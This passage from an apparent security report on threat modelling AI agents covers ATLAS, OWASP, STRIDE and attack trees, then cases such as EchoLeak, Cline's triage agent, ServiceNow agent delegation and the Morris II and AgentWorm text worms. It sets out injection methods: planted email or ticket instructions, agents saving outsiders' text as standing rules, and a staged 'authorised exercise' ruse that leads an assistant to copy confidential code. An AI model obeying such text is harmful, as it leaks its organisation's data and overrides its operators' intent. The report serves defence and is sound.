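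The most useful ATLAS entry for connected agents is probably AI Agent Tool Invocation. PromptRiskDB's *AI Agent Tool Invocation*, a third-party copy of the entry, describes an attacker with access to an agent using the agent's tools to reach other applications, data sources or code execution. MITRE files this technique under execution, privilege escalation and lateral movement, so the booking theft fits naturally in ATLAS, although it is a poor fit for ATT&CK's definition of lateral movement. PromptRiskDB shows only the first two tactics, so an analyst who relied on it would miss the connection with lateral movement.

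Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, worked with MITRE on the first 14 agent-specific techniques and sub-techniques in ATLAS. ATLAS has grown quickly since. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies from one phase of work, and a move to monthly releases. It also describes a filter for separating emerging techniques from mature ones. A team should record which release it used, since a technique missing from last year's threat model may not have been in the catalogue then.

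The analyst can use the entries in either catalogue to name the steps of a path in terms that other security teams recognise, and to look for missing steps. Neither catalogue can show that a particular agent reaches a particular database. An entry under lateral movement describes a way attackers can move between systems where the connections allow it.

### OWASP's list for agents

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, is a much shorter catalogue that OWASP released in December 2025. Its ten entries are goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents.

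Three of these threats directly concern how attacks and malfunctions spread. Identity and privilege abuse covers agents that use leaked credentials to act far beyond their intended scope. Insecure communication covers forged messages that misdirect whole groups of agents. Cascading failures occur when false signals pass through automated pipelines and do more harm as they go. The booking company has a single agent, so it can set aside forged messages between agents for now. But false records that reach the payment worker are a small cascading failure.

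The entries overlap because some describe causes and others consequences. The booking theft counts as goal hijacking, tool misuse and arguably identity abuse, so the number of entries a system matches does not measure its risk. Sotiropoulos and his co-authors name an example for only six of the ten entries in their announcement, although they insist that the risks are not theoretical. The other four are the three entries on spread and the one on the exploitation of trust. The missing examples do not mean that these risks are rare, but the announcement gives a team little help in judging how often they occur.

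Even a good catalogue has to be narrowed down to the threats relevant to a given system. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 198 papers on attacks and defences and concluded that the number of known threats makes this hard. It sorts threats by type of use, such as chatbot or agent, and by design choices, such as where the prompt's contents come from and which resources the system can access. For the booking assistant, those two design choices are enough to single out the support mailbox and the production database.

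Guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, concentrates on controls. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays that adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft of a profile that applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Both are more useful for deciding what to do about a threat than for finding one. These documents may change, so a team that must follow NIST guidance should check their current status.

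### One attachment, two methods

In one exchange at the booking company, a customer emails a document, and the assistant reads it, queries the database and replies. The diagram has one external entity (the customer), one process (the assistant), one data store (the database) and four data flows (email, query, result and reply). STRIDE's usual categories for each element give 2 + 6 + 3 + (4 × 3) = 23 combinations to consider.

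Several of the threat categories produce useful findings. Under spoofing, a stranger could write in a customer's name and ask for that customer's booking, without using any hidden instructions. Under repudiation, the database log records the production account but not whose message prompted the query. Under denial of service, a heavy query could stall the database. Elevation of privilege at the assistant covers the injection, because a customer who is only allowed to send mail gets a database command executed.

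The theft, however, appears in the table as three separate entries: elevation of privilege at the assistant, information disclosure in the result, and information disclosure in the reply. Nothing in the table connects these entries, and treating them separately can lead to the wrong fix. Encryption is the standard remedy for disclosure on a data flow, but encrypting the reply does not help when the thief is its intended recipient.

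For an attack tree, the analyst puts the harm at the root: customer records reach an outsider. Either of two branches is enough.

- Through the assistant, with every step in order:
  - the attacker's text reaches the prompt, by attachment, email body or web page;
  - the model acts on it;
  - the assistant reads the records with the production login;
  - the records leave, by email, by an image link in Telegram or through the browser.
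- Through malware, with every step in order:
  - the malware runs on the workstation;
  - it reads the production login from the settings file;
  - it logs in to the database and copies the records.

The tree shows that scanning attachments closes only one of three ways in. Both branches use the production login from the settings file, so removing that login would obstruct both, but the assistant would then need a narrower way to look up bookings.

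This tree leaves out the stalled database and the uninformative log because neither is a way of stealing records. The analyst would need another tree for the outage, and might never think to draw one for the log. The impostor who asks for someone else's booking belongs in the tree, but an analyst focused on hidden instructions could easily forget that branch. Neither exercise covers the mistaken cancellation of paid bookings unless the analyst deliberately includes errors.

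The two methods therefore work best in sequence, with the threats identified using STRIDE serving as input for the trees. Nagaraja and Bahsi followed this order for a healthcare assistant. They applied STRIDE to each element of its diagram, combined the results with ATLAS, OWASP's list for language models and conventional infrastructure threats, and assigned the threats to eight security boundaries. They then built trees for three harms: interference in medical procedures, leaked health records and loss of access. Their case study shows that the sequence is workable, but it does not measure whether building the trees revealed anything that STRIDE alone would have missed.

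### Which method suits which system

The table compares the four methods on the features that matter most for connected AI. The entries are deductions from how each method works, not results of a trial.

| | STRIDE by element | MAESTRO | Attack tree | Attack graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step paths | No, unless the analyst links the entries | Partly, through cross-layer threats | Yes, towards one chosen harm | Yes, from one starting point to every reachable harm |
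| Accidental causes | Only with added questions | Partly, as misaligned goals | Yes, if the analyst adds errors as branches | Only with added rules for faults |
| Delegated identities | Partly, under spoofing, repudiation and elevation of privilege | Yes, as attacks on agent identity | If the analyst writes them as steps | If the input includes permissions and tokens |
| Links made at run time | Only if someone drew them | Partly, through threats to agent registries and discovery | Only if the analyst foresees them | If the input covers everything the permissions allow |
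| Ranked output | No | Yes, by likelihood and impact | After the analyst assigns values to the leaves | After the analyst assigns values to the actions |

There is little direct evidence for choosing between methods, so the choice rests mainly on argument. The comparison by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues is a good reason not to rely on one method alone, but it was a test by researchers on one system, so it cannot show which method an ordinary development team would use best.

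Applying STRIDE to a data flow diagram and then drawing trees for the few worst harms is a sensible choice for an early design, because neither method needs a finished configuration. A developer working alone could start with one tree per serious harm and use OWASP's ten entries to check for missing branches.

An attack graph becomes practical once the system is running, because the analyst can read the actual accounts, permissions and network rules. Software can generate the conventional part of the graph, and the analyst adds rules for what the model might do with text it reads. The team should recalculate the graph whenever the agent gets a new tool or credential, since one new fact in *K*<sub>0</sub> can make several rounds of further steps possible.

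A system of many agents needs broad coverage first, which MAESTRO's layers and OWASP's entries on identity, communication and cascades can provide. A graph is better than a tree for mapping the paths, because agents can pass messages in circles and a tree has no loops. With a tree, the analyst would have to copy the same branch for every route a message might take. A graph shows each agent once, with arrows for the messages, delegated tasks and shared memory that connect it to the others. If the main concern is error rather than attack, hazard-analysis methods from safety engineering are a better starting point than any of the four.

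## Attack paths from an AI component into enterprise systems

An attack graph contains every path that an agent's permissions allow, usually more than a team can examine closely. Published cases help the team decide where to look first, because they show which kinds of link people have already used. A threat model should record whether each case was a researcher's demonstration that a path works or a real attack with victims.

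### Seven stages of a prompt-based attack

Brodt and colleagues divide prompt-based attacks into seven stages, adapting the "kill chain" that security teams have long used to describe conventional intrusions:

1. Initial access: prompt injection.
2. Privilege escalation: a jailbreak, if the model would otherwise refuse.
3. Reconnaissance: following the injected text, the model finds out which files, tools and data the application can reach.
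4. Persistence: the instructions survive into later sessions.
5. Command and control: the application keeps fetching new instructions from a place the attacker controls.
6. Lateral movement: the attack reaches other agents, users, applications or systems.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker achieves the intended harm, such as stealing data, moving money or running code on a machine.

In a conventional intrusion, the attacker has to study the target before breaking in. When the attack goes through an AI component, the model does this reconnaissance after entry, so the attacker can plant text on a web page without knowing which applications will read it. Planted text persists more strongly in an assistant's long-term memory, where it enters every later prompt, than in an email or document, where it does nothing until a search happens to retrieve it.

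Attackers can skip or merge stages. The main dependency is that command and control requires both persistence and an application that fetches content from the internet.

Lateral movement is defined more broadly here than by MITRE. It includes text copying itself from one AI application to another and an assistant opening another program on the same device. In one demonstration, a calendar invitation made Google Assistant launch Zoom and stream video of the user.

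The number of stages in an attack does not reliably indicate how much damage it does. The theft from the booking company needs only two or three stages, depending on whether the database query counts as lateral movement, but it exposes every customer record. Brodt and colleagues list three stages for an attack on the coding agent Devin, but the attack ended with conventional malware running on the machine. The malware then gave the attacker persistence and remote control, which the classification leaves out because they no longer depended on prompts.

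### What the 36 cases can show

Brodt and colleagues applied the stages to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. They report that at least 21 crossed four or more stages in their abstract, but at least 15 in their introduction. Their table lists 22, of which 13 crossed four stages and nine crossed five, the most in any case. Seven of the 22 date from 2024 and 15 from 2025 or January 2026, so the introduction's figure probably covers only the later period.

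They conclude that attacks have grown steadily longer. The table supports this from 2023, when none of the three cases crossed four stages, to 2024, when seven of 12 did. After that, the average rose only slightly, from 3.75 stages in 2024 to 3.95 in the later period, and the maximum has stayed at five since March 2024. Lateral movement appears in 11 of the 36 cases, and command and control through prompts in only two.

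These figures do not measure how often such attacks happen. Brodt and colleagues selected prominent cases, most of them demonstrations by security researchers, who have much more reason to publish a long, surprising attack chain than a failed one. One researcher, Johann Rehberger, is the cited source for 12 of the 36, so the totals depend heavily on which products he chose to test. Nobody knows how many attacks were attempted or how many deployed systems were vulnerable. The review shows that multi-stage attacks work against products in general use, so they belong in a threat model, but it does not provide enough evidence to estimate their probability.

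### An assistant that misuses its own permissions

The closest real case to the booking theft is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their organisation's mail and documents and adding relevant passages to the prompt. Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* how an outsider with no account could extract internal data with a single crafted email, without an employee clicking anything. Once Copilot had retrieved the email, the attacker's instructions and the organisation's private material were in the same prompt. The attack had to get past a Microsoft classifier that looks for injected instructions and a filter that removes links.

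Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, names three preconditions for data theft: the system can read private data, it reads text from an attacker, and it can send data out. He had already seen this pattern in a dozen products. The stolen data typically leaves in a link's URL, as it can through the booking company's Telegram app.

The attack crosses the organisation's boundary twice, entering with the email and leaving with the answer. It uses the employee's access rights, because Copilot searches whatever that employee is allowed to read. Brodt and colleagues count four stages in this attack and no lateral movement, even though it passes from a mailbox to other internal data and then to an outside server. An analyst who searched their table only for lateral movement would miss this attack.

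EchoLeak is a demonstrated vulnerability with no known victims. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw and told Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished patching it about four months later, in May. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, Microsoft says that no attacker used the flaw to reach customers' data, but outsiders cannot easily check this. When Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit in their subtitle, they mean that it worked on a product in use.

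A threat model should include a link from Copilot's displayed answer to an outside server. The attack needed no click, so some software must have contacted the attacker's address by itself, as the Telegram app does. A designer would naturally miss this link by drawing only an arrow from Copilot to the employee.

### Tokens held by an AI integration

An attacker can also steal the credentials that an AI product holds, without attacking its model. Drift is an AI chatbot for company websites, owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Many customers had connected it to their Salesforce accounts, which store sales and support records. To access these accounts, Drift held delegated OAuth tokens, which work without the customer's password, and refresh tokens, which are used to get new access tokens when the old ones expire.

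According to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott, intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform at times between March and June 2025 and stole tokens that connected Drift to other services. From 8 August to at least 18 August, they used such tokens, which Salesforce accepted as valid, to copy data out of customers' Salesforce accounts. Krebs on Security (2025) relays Google's finding that the theft involved no vulnerability in Salesforce.

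The attack depended on one supplier storing working tokens for many customers. In Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*, Google analyst Tyler McLellan says that a single token stolen from Salesloft could be used to reach the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. The attack moved from the supplier into each customer's records, using authority that the customer had delegated to Drift. The reported path did not involve the chatbot's model.

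Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The exploitation was real, but this figure is not a count of confirmed thefts. The known scope also grew during the investigation. In its first notice, on 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention stolen tokens. On 28 August, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extended the warning to Drift's other integrations and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

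The thieves then searched the copied data for passwords and keys to other services, including Amazon and Snowflake, a cloud data platform. When McLellan spoke, Google's investigators had seen no further intrusions using those credentials.

A customer's diagram would probably have shown the website, the chatbot and Salesforce. It also needed the supplier's token store, with an arrow to the customer's Salesforce records to show that a breach at Salesloft could reach them without passing through the website or the chatbot. It needed a second arrow from those records to every account whose password someone had pasted into them.

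### A build pipeline with an AI helper

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant developed on GitHub. On 21 December 2025 its developers added an AI agent, running on Claude, to sort the problem reports that users file there. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report. The report's title went directly into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run shell commands.

The sorting job looked harmless on its own. It could read the code, which was public anyway, and write to the reports. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, explains why that was not the limit of its reach. GitHub lets automated jobs in the same project share a cache, a store of files kept to save time on later runs. Cline's nightly release job loaded files from this cache and had access to the credentials for publishing new versions. Someone who controlled the sorting job could therefore plant files in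 the cache, and the release job would run them. Its credentials were as powerful as the ones for full releases, because the npm token covered the whole package. (npm is the main public registry for JavaScript software.)

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, discovered this path and reported it privately on 1 January 2026. He got no useful answer and published *Clinejection* on his blog, adnanthekhan, on 9 February. He had confirmed in a copy of Cline's project that Claude would follow instructions in a report's title, and he worked out the later steps from the project's configuration.

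Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes of the publication and began replacing its credentials. But its staff deleted the wrong npm token, and npm's management page then showed no active tokens, so they believed they had finished. On 17 February, an unknown party used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The release, which stayed available for about eight hours, added only a script that installed OpenClaw on the user's computer.

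The token was certainly misused, but nobody has established how the intruder obtained it. Khan found that the nightly release job had failed between 31 January and 3 February in ways that looked like cache tampering. On 10 February, an anonymous correspondent told him they had working Cline credentials. He presumes that the person behind the release had exploited the same flaw. This is plausible, but the evidence does not show that anyone got in through the AI agent.

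Particle's *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* reports roughly 4,000 downloads. The number of affected machines could be well below that, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. Cline's extensions for code editors, which have millions of installations, were unaffected. The added software, OpenClaw, is the booking company's assistant, and its default settings give it a shell outside any sandbox. Rizwan is therefore too generous in calling it legitimate and saying that it poses no security risk. OpenClaw needs some setup before it can do much, but the same script could have installed anything.

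The demonstrated path was possible because strangers could write into the prompt of an agent with a shell, and that agent's sorting job shared a cache with the more powerful release job. An attacker could enter Cline's build system through the sorting job, which had limited authority, use the cache to gain the release job's authority to publish, and then reach users' computers. A list of the agent's own GitHub permissions would not have revealed the link between the two jobs, since any job in the project could use the cache.

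### Compromised AI packages

In March 2026, a group known as TeamPCP put malicious code into releases of LiteLLM, a Python library that gives developers one interface to models from many suppliers. A server running LiteLLM is an attractive target for theft because it needs a key for each supplier it connects to.

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a widely used tool that scans software for known vulnerabilities. According to Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM*, the group exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's build system in late February and extracted a privileged token. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, trace the weakness to a type of automated job that outsiders can trigger by proposing a code change. Trivy's developers disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced credentials, but Trivy was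 compromised again on 19 March.

According to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), the group next spread a worm through npm packages and then compromised KICS, a scanner from the security company Checkmarx. On 24 March it published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. Three days later it did the same with Telnyx, a package for a communications service.

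*Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the LiteLLM releases collected login keys, cloud credentials and settings files, and left a backdoor. They also carried tools for spreading through Kubernetes, software that runs applications across a group of machines. The attack required the malicious version to be installed on a machine with useful credentials, but it did not require prompt injection. Once installed, the code ran with the permissions of whatever program loaded it. The attack moved from a public registry into an organisation's server, and from there it could reach the organisation's cloud accounts.

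These were real attacks that caused losses. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* summarises a report by Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, which responded to several of the resulting break-ins. TeamPCP stole proprietary AI data and credentials for AI services. Some of its attacks also involved steering a model, through prompt injection against AI coding assistants and AI-based security scanners.

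The number of victims is much less certain. The named projects are Trivy, KICS, LiteLLM and Telnyx, and the npm worm adds an unspecified number of packages. Paganini reports that LiteLLM has more than 95 million downloads a month, but that figure covers every version. It mostly indicates how far a malicious release could spread, so a threat model should not use it as a victim count.

For LiteLLM's maintainers, the missing link probably ran from the Trivy scanner in their build system to their publishing credentials, since Paganini calls the Trivy breach the likely way in. For an organisation using LiteLLM, the missing links ran from PyPI to the server that held its model keys, and from that server to its Kubernetes machines. A security scanner in a build system has access to secrets, as other programs there do, but it is easy to leave off a map of these links because people think of it as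 a defence.

### Is this a new kind of lateral movement?

Attackers have traditionally moved between systems either through the network or with stolen identities. In *AI agents as attack pivots*, security consultant Christian Schneider (2026) proposes a third class, "agent-mediated" lateral movement. It involves an agent that reads from a source anyone can write to and has access to a system few people can reach. The attacker places text in the source, and the agent acts on it using connections it already has.

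He distinguishes agent-mediated attacks from ordinary credential abuse, in which the attacker obtains a token or password and uses it. In an agent-mediated attack, the attacker influences the component that decides how to use the credential, without ever touching it. He recognises this as a confused deputy, so the principle goes back at least to Hardy's 1988 compiler example. The new element, in his view, is the combination of access to many systems, action without approval at each boundary, and a channel that mixes instructions with data.

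Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), based on a year of client assessments, concludes that the most pressing problems are rarely attacks specific to AI. The assessments found missing inventories, unscanned software and old mistakes in file permissions, which an AI search tool makes easier to discover. One company's leaders worried about model theft and training-data poisoning, although their application called an outside supplier's model and had no model or training data of its own. The conclusion comes from experience with real systems, but Mandiant gives no counts, and its clients are not a representative sample.

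The four cases can be used to test both positions.

| Case | Did injected text steer a model? | Did the attacker obtain a credential? | What would a conventional review have criticised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Yes, in a demonstration | No | Answers could send data to an outside server |
| Salesloft Drift | No | Yes, customers' tokens | One supplier held working tokens for hundreds of customers |
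| Cline release | Possible, but unproven for the actual release | Yes, the npm token | Strangers' text could lead to shell commands; a shared cache; a token left active |
| LiteLLM releases | Not in the reported path | Probably, through Trivy | A build system that outsiders could exploit |

Only EchoLeak fits Schneider's definition from start to finish, and it has no known victims. In the Cline case, at most the first step fits, since the final step was ordinary use of an exposed token. In the two cases that most clearly harmed other organisations, the attackers relied on credentials and software distribution. In this small, hand-picked set of cases, Mandiant's side better explains the damage so far.

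In both Cline and Trivy, a stranger's contribution could start an automated job that provided a route to release credentials. Cline's job used a language model, but Trivy's weakness did not depend on one. Khan believes AI agents give attackers an easier way into build systems they could already enter by other means, and Rizwan considers only the combination of techniques new.

Schneider also overstates some of his evidence. He says Cline's agent publishes packages as part of its normal work, but it had no permission to publish, and the attacker needed the cache to reach a job that did. He first presents the AI path as the way the token was stolen, then later concedes that this is only very likely. His two other examples, in which instructions are hidden in a cloud server's labels and in the comment field of a customer's order, are staged. He is also impressed that "six independent organizations"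 reached the same conclusion, but two of his six items come from OWASP and two from the Cloud Security Alliance. Their agreement shows that specialists take the pattern seriously, but it doesn't show that attackers use it often.

Explaining these attacks by excessive permissions can overlook the danger of combining reasonable ones. In EchoLeak, Copilot had to read mail and internal documents because its purpose is to answer questions about them. Each permission was reasonable, but together they were dangerous once Copilot also had a way to send data out. A reviewer could call that outbound route excessive, but would have to know that text in an email can control what passes through it. Reviewing each permission separately would probably miss the problem.

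Help Net Security describes an even clearer example from Mandiant's own tests. Testers persuaded a company's internal assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise, and gave it a token for their own GitHub account. The assistant then copied confidential code to that account. Neither a search for stolen tokens nor a list of permitted websites would have caught this, because the token was the testers' own and the company allowed traffic to GitHub. In another test, which Mandiant reports, the testers used an ordinary access-control flaw to plant a standing instruction in a user's profile. The rest of the attack depended on the agent, which then emailed them private data at every login.

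There is little evidence on how often attackers reach enterprise systems through an AI component. In its announcement of Mandiant's yearly report on intrusions, Google Cloud attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to basic human and systemic failures, and does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. That passage is mainly about attackers who use AI themselves, and the period it covers ends before the Cline and TeamPCP incidents, so it is limited evidence about attacks through a company's own agents.

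Calling the principle "new" is therefore an overstatement, but the label is useful for a link that conventional maps tend to omit, in which an outsider's text causes a system to use authority that the outsider never holds. An analyst has to draw this link separately from credential theft because the two require different incident responses. Cline ended the misuse of its npm token by revoking it. Replacing Copilot's credentials would not have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot would have followed the instructions in the same email using the new credentials.

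## Attacks that spread between AI applications and agents

An attacker's text can travel beyond the first AI component that reads it. If that component's output enters another component's prompt, the second model may treat that output as an instruction. *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a weakness that appears when language models work together. If the text also makes each component pass it on, the attack can keep spreading without further action by the attacker.

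### How text changes hands

The simplest way for an attack to pass from one AI application or agent to another is a direct message, such as a chat post or an email. Agents can also share a memory or a document, so one can save a note that another loads days later. An application can publish a web page, a software package or a code repository that unrelated applications read. In AgentHopper, a demonstration reviewed by Brodt and colleagues, a prompt spread between AI coding assistants through git repositories, which store source code and its history. An agent can also delegate a task to another agent with wider permissions.

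Each handover between agents can remove the evidence that text came from an untrusted source. A model often rewrites what it has read, which may remove phrases that a scanner would have recognised and any markers that the software put around outside content. The software then sends the result from the agent's own account, so the next agent receives a message from a known agent, with nothing in it to show that a stranger's email started the exchange.

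Saving the text can even give it more authority. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, got OpenClaw agents to copy a stranger's chat message into the file that holds their standing instructions. OpenClaw loads this file into the prompt at the start of every session without checking who wrote each line, so the message then had the same authority as the owner's rules.

Liu and colleagues recommend a zero-trust approach, in which components check every message and get only the permissions they need. Checking the sender's identity stops forged messages, but not harmful messages sent by a compromised agent under its own identity. Liu and colleagues also recommend formal verification of model outputs, which is hard to apply to ordinary prose because someone would first have to define exactly what makes a sentence harmful.

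### Delegation in Now Assist

ServiceNow's software handles support tickets and other internal requests for organisations, and Now Assist adds AI agents to it. In tests by Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, one of these agents recruited a more powerful one to carry out an attacker's instructions, The Hacker News reported in November 2025.

Costello, writing for AppOmni, describes deploying two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents so that only an administrator could use them. One reads and categorises support tickets, and the other can read, create and update records. He then created an ordinary user who could file tickets but not read other people's. As that user, he filed a ticket with instructions for any agent that read it to copy a confidential ticket's text into the new ticket, using other agents if necessary.

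When the administrator ran the categorising agent on the ticket, it brought in the record agent, which copied the confidential text into the ticket, where the ordinary user who owned it could read the text. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a user the administrator role and, where email was enabled, to send records out.

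Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of whoever starts the interaction, in this case the administrator. The categorising agent therefore already had the administrator's access rights. It had no tool for changing records, but gained access to one by delegating to another agent.

Three default settings made the recruitment possible. The available models supported agent discovery, agents deployed to the same channel joined the same team, and publishing an agent made it discoverable. ServiceNow told Costello that it intended this behaviour, and updated its documentation. He agrees that it "isn't a bug in the AI". Still, customers who keep the default discovery settings often don't realise that their agents can recruit each other. The attack also needs tools that run without approval. Costello advises requiring a person to approve powerful actions and putting agents with different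 tasks in separate teams. He also recommends monitoring, which his company was selling. His account describes tests and reports no victims.

### Morris II

A worm is malware that copies itself from one computer to another. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built a worm made of text and named it Morris II, after the internet worm of 1988. Their main target was an email assistant that searches old messages for context before drafting a reply. The attacker's email contains instructions telling the model to repeat them in its reply and add private details from other messages. The assistant stores the email, retrieves it later while answering someone else, and sends that person the instructions along with the private details. If the recipient uses a similar assistant, the worm can spread further in the same way.

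The first version of the study tested GPT-4 and Gemini Pro on 50 emails from one researcher's account. For each new email, the attack worked only if the search retrieved the malicious message and the model then obeyed it. Including more old emails as context made retrieval more likely but obedience less likely. With 5 to 15 emails, Gemini always obeyed, but the search retrieved the malicious message only 5–10% of the time. With 35 to 50 emails, retrieval rose to 65–100%, but Gemini obeyed in at most 30% of cases. The attack worked best with 20 to 30 emails, where Cohen and colleagues estimate that it would spread once in every two to five emails received.

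In a later version, Cohen and colleagues used 2,000 emails from 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company whose mail is public. When Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote replies or expanded drafts with 20 emails as context, the attack succeeded in about 20% of cases. The malicious email opened with a paragraph about Enron to make retrieval more likely. In a separate test, the search found the email 77% of the time with this opening and 20% of the time with a generic greeting.

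The researchers also passed the text through simulated chains of 20 employees, assuming that retrieval succeeded at every hop. The instructions and the data theft worked more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh hop, then fell to 40–80% by the twentieth, depending on the amount of context. In a comparison of models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at around 100%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64%.

The researchers used real emails and models, but tested them in a lab with their own assistant. They calculated the worm's spread from separate success rates, without releasing it into a working mail network. Their conclusion that it would reach a new user every five emails assumes that people send drafts containing a conspicuous block of instructions and that the recipients use a vulnerable assistant. The attack did not send the private data back to the attacker, because the mail application chose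 the recipients.

As a defence, Cohen and colleagues built a filter that flags suspicious similarity between a model's input and output. It caught every worm in their main test and raised false alarms on 1.5% of harmless cases. The filter may work less well against an attack that passes on only a link, since there is little copied text to detect.

### AgentWorm and later work

Zhang and colleagues' experiment is closer to a real deployment because it used an unmodified copy of OpenClaw, the booking company's assistant. Several separately configured agents ran on one machine and communicated through software that imitated chat channels. An infected agent had up to three attempts to infect another, each lasting up to eight conversational turns. It could share a web link, recommend an add-on skill or send the instructions directly.

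A trial counted as a success only if the victim saved the instructions, carried out the harmful action after a restart and passed the instructions on. Across 2,250 trials with five models, 63% succeeded. Attacks through skills succeeded in 82% of trials, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web links. The success rate for skills was only 53% with Kimi-K2.5, although Zhang and colleagues call skills "universally vulnerable". The researchers had installed skill packages in advance, so the test may have left out an obstacle that a real attack would face.

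In chains of up to five hops, the success rate per hop was 96% for skills, 86% for web links and 74% for direct messages. Links and skill files stay the same at every hop, but a model has to write out a direct message again each time, and the wording became vaguer and less commanding. This rewriting hides where a message came from, but it can also weaken the attack. Zhang and colleagues don't say which model they used for these chains. It was probably their default, Minimax-M2.5, which was also the most easily infected.

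They tested several defences with four of the models, starting from a success rate of 65%:

- General advice to be cautious reduced the rate to 55%.
- Telling the agent to treat outside content as data reduced it to 53%.
- An explicit rule against changing its own files at an outsider's request reduced it to 37%. The rule often failed because the agent read it and the attacker's text from the same file and gave them equal weight.
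- Restricting shell commands stopped the harmful actions, but 70% of the agents still passed the instructions on.
- Running the tools in a sandbox reduced every measure to zero, because the agent's changes to its instruction file disappeared when the session ended.

Zhang and colleagues' sandbox result comes from testing whether infected agents spread the text in a fresh conversation. A sandboxed agent might still repeat the text in the conversation where it arrived, because OpenClaw's message tool runs outside the sandbox, as the booking company's map showed.

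The test agents had no human observers and little other traffic, so Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread and lower success per hop in practice. Their assumption of default settings is more realistic, since none of the 14 active deployments whose configuration files they found on GitHub had turned the sandbox on. That sample includes only deployments whose owners published their settings.

The attack also worked on Hermes Agent, an independent product, after some adaptation. With Minimax, it succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw. Hermes scans new skills for dangerous patterns and blocked the attack's original skills every time, but reworded versions passed. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) automates the search for files that agents on different platforms save and later reread, and develops instructions that survive summarising. A defence that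 depends on the details of one product, or on each summary weakening the attack, may therefore not last.

A different kind of AI worm uses a language model to carry out its attacks. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes one that breaks into computers through ordinary software flaws and plans each attack as it goes. In an isolated network, it used public security advisories to exploit three flaws published after its model's training ended. It can infect computers that don't run any AI, so a threat model should treat it as a conventional intrusion.

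### When an outbreak grows

Whether a self-spreading prompt dies out depends on how many new infections each infected agent causes. In the simplest model,

*R* = *k* × *p*

where *k* is the number of clean agents that an infected agent contacts before someone repairs it, and *p* is the probability that a contact produces another agent able to spread the infection.

With 5 contacts and a 15% success rate, *R* is 0.75. Each round of infections is smaller than the last on average, and the outbreak tends to die out after about four infections in total, counting the original. With a 30% success rate, *R* is 1.5, so the outbreak can grow. If the five contacts succeed or fail independently, an outbreak that starts with one agent still has about a 32% chance of dying out by chance alone.

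The table applies the formula to AgentWorm's results, assuming five contacts, as Zhang and colleagues do. We calculated the values of *R* for first attempts ourselves, in the same way.

| Model | Success on first attempt | *R* | Success within three attempts | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 3.1 | 84% | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 2.7 | 78% | 3.9 |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 2.4 | 56% | 2.8 |
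| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 2.3 | 56% | 2.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 1.1 | 40% | 2.0 |

These values are not forecasts, because the five contacts are an assumption, not a measurement. With two contacts, Kimi's *R* would be only 0.8. The success rates also exclude agents that spread the text without carrying out the harmful action. Counting those agents would raise Kimi's *R* from 2.0 to 2.75, since Kimi agents passed the text on in 55% of trials.

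The formula assumes that agents are alike, that contacts succeed independently, and that *k* covers the whole time an agent stays infected. Zhang and colleagues count five contacts per round, but the saved instructions survived all five restarts in each of 90 trials. An agent that causes 0.75 infections per round and stays infected for two rounds causes 1.5 in total, enough for the outbreak to grow. Zhang and colleagues' longer projection accounts for this by assuming that people clean a fixed share of infected agents each round. If they clean half, 37–58% of agents are still infected in the long run, but this figure also depends on the assumed five contacts.

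When agents share a model, attacks on them do not succeed or fail independently, so an average success rate across models can hide a severe local outbreak. Suppose 30% of agents run a model that always follows the attacker's instructions, and the rest run models that never do. The average success rate is 30%, but *R* is 5 inside a company whose agents all use the vulnerable model and 0 inside a company that uses only the other models.

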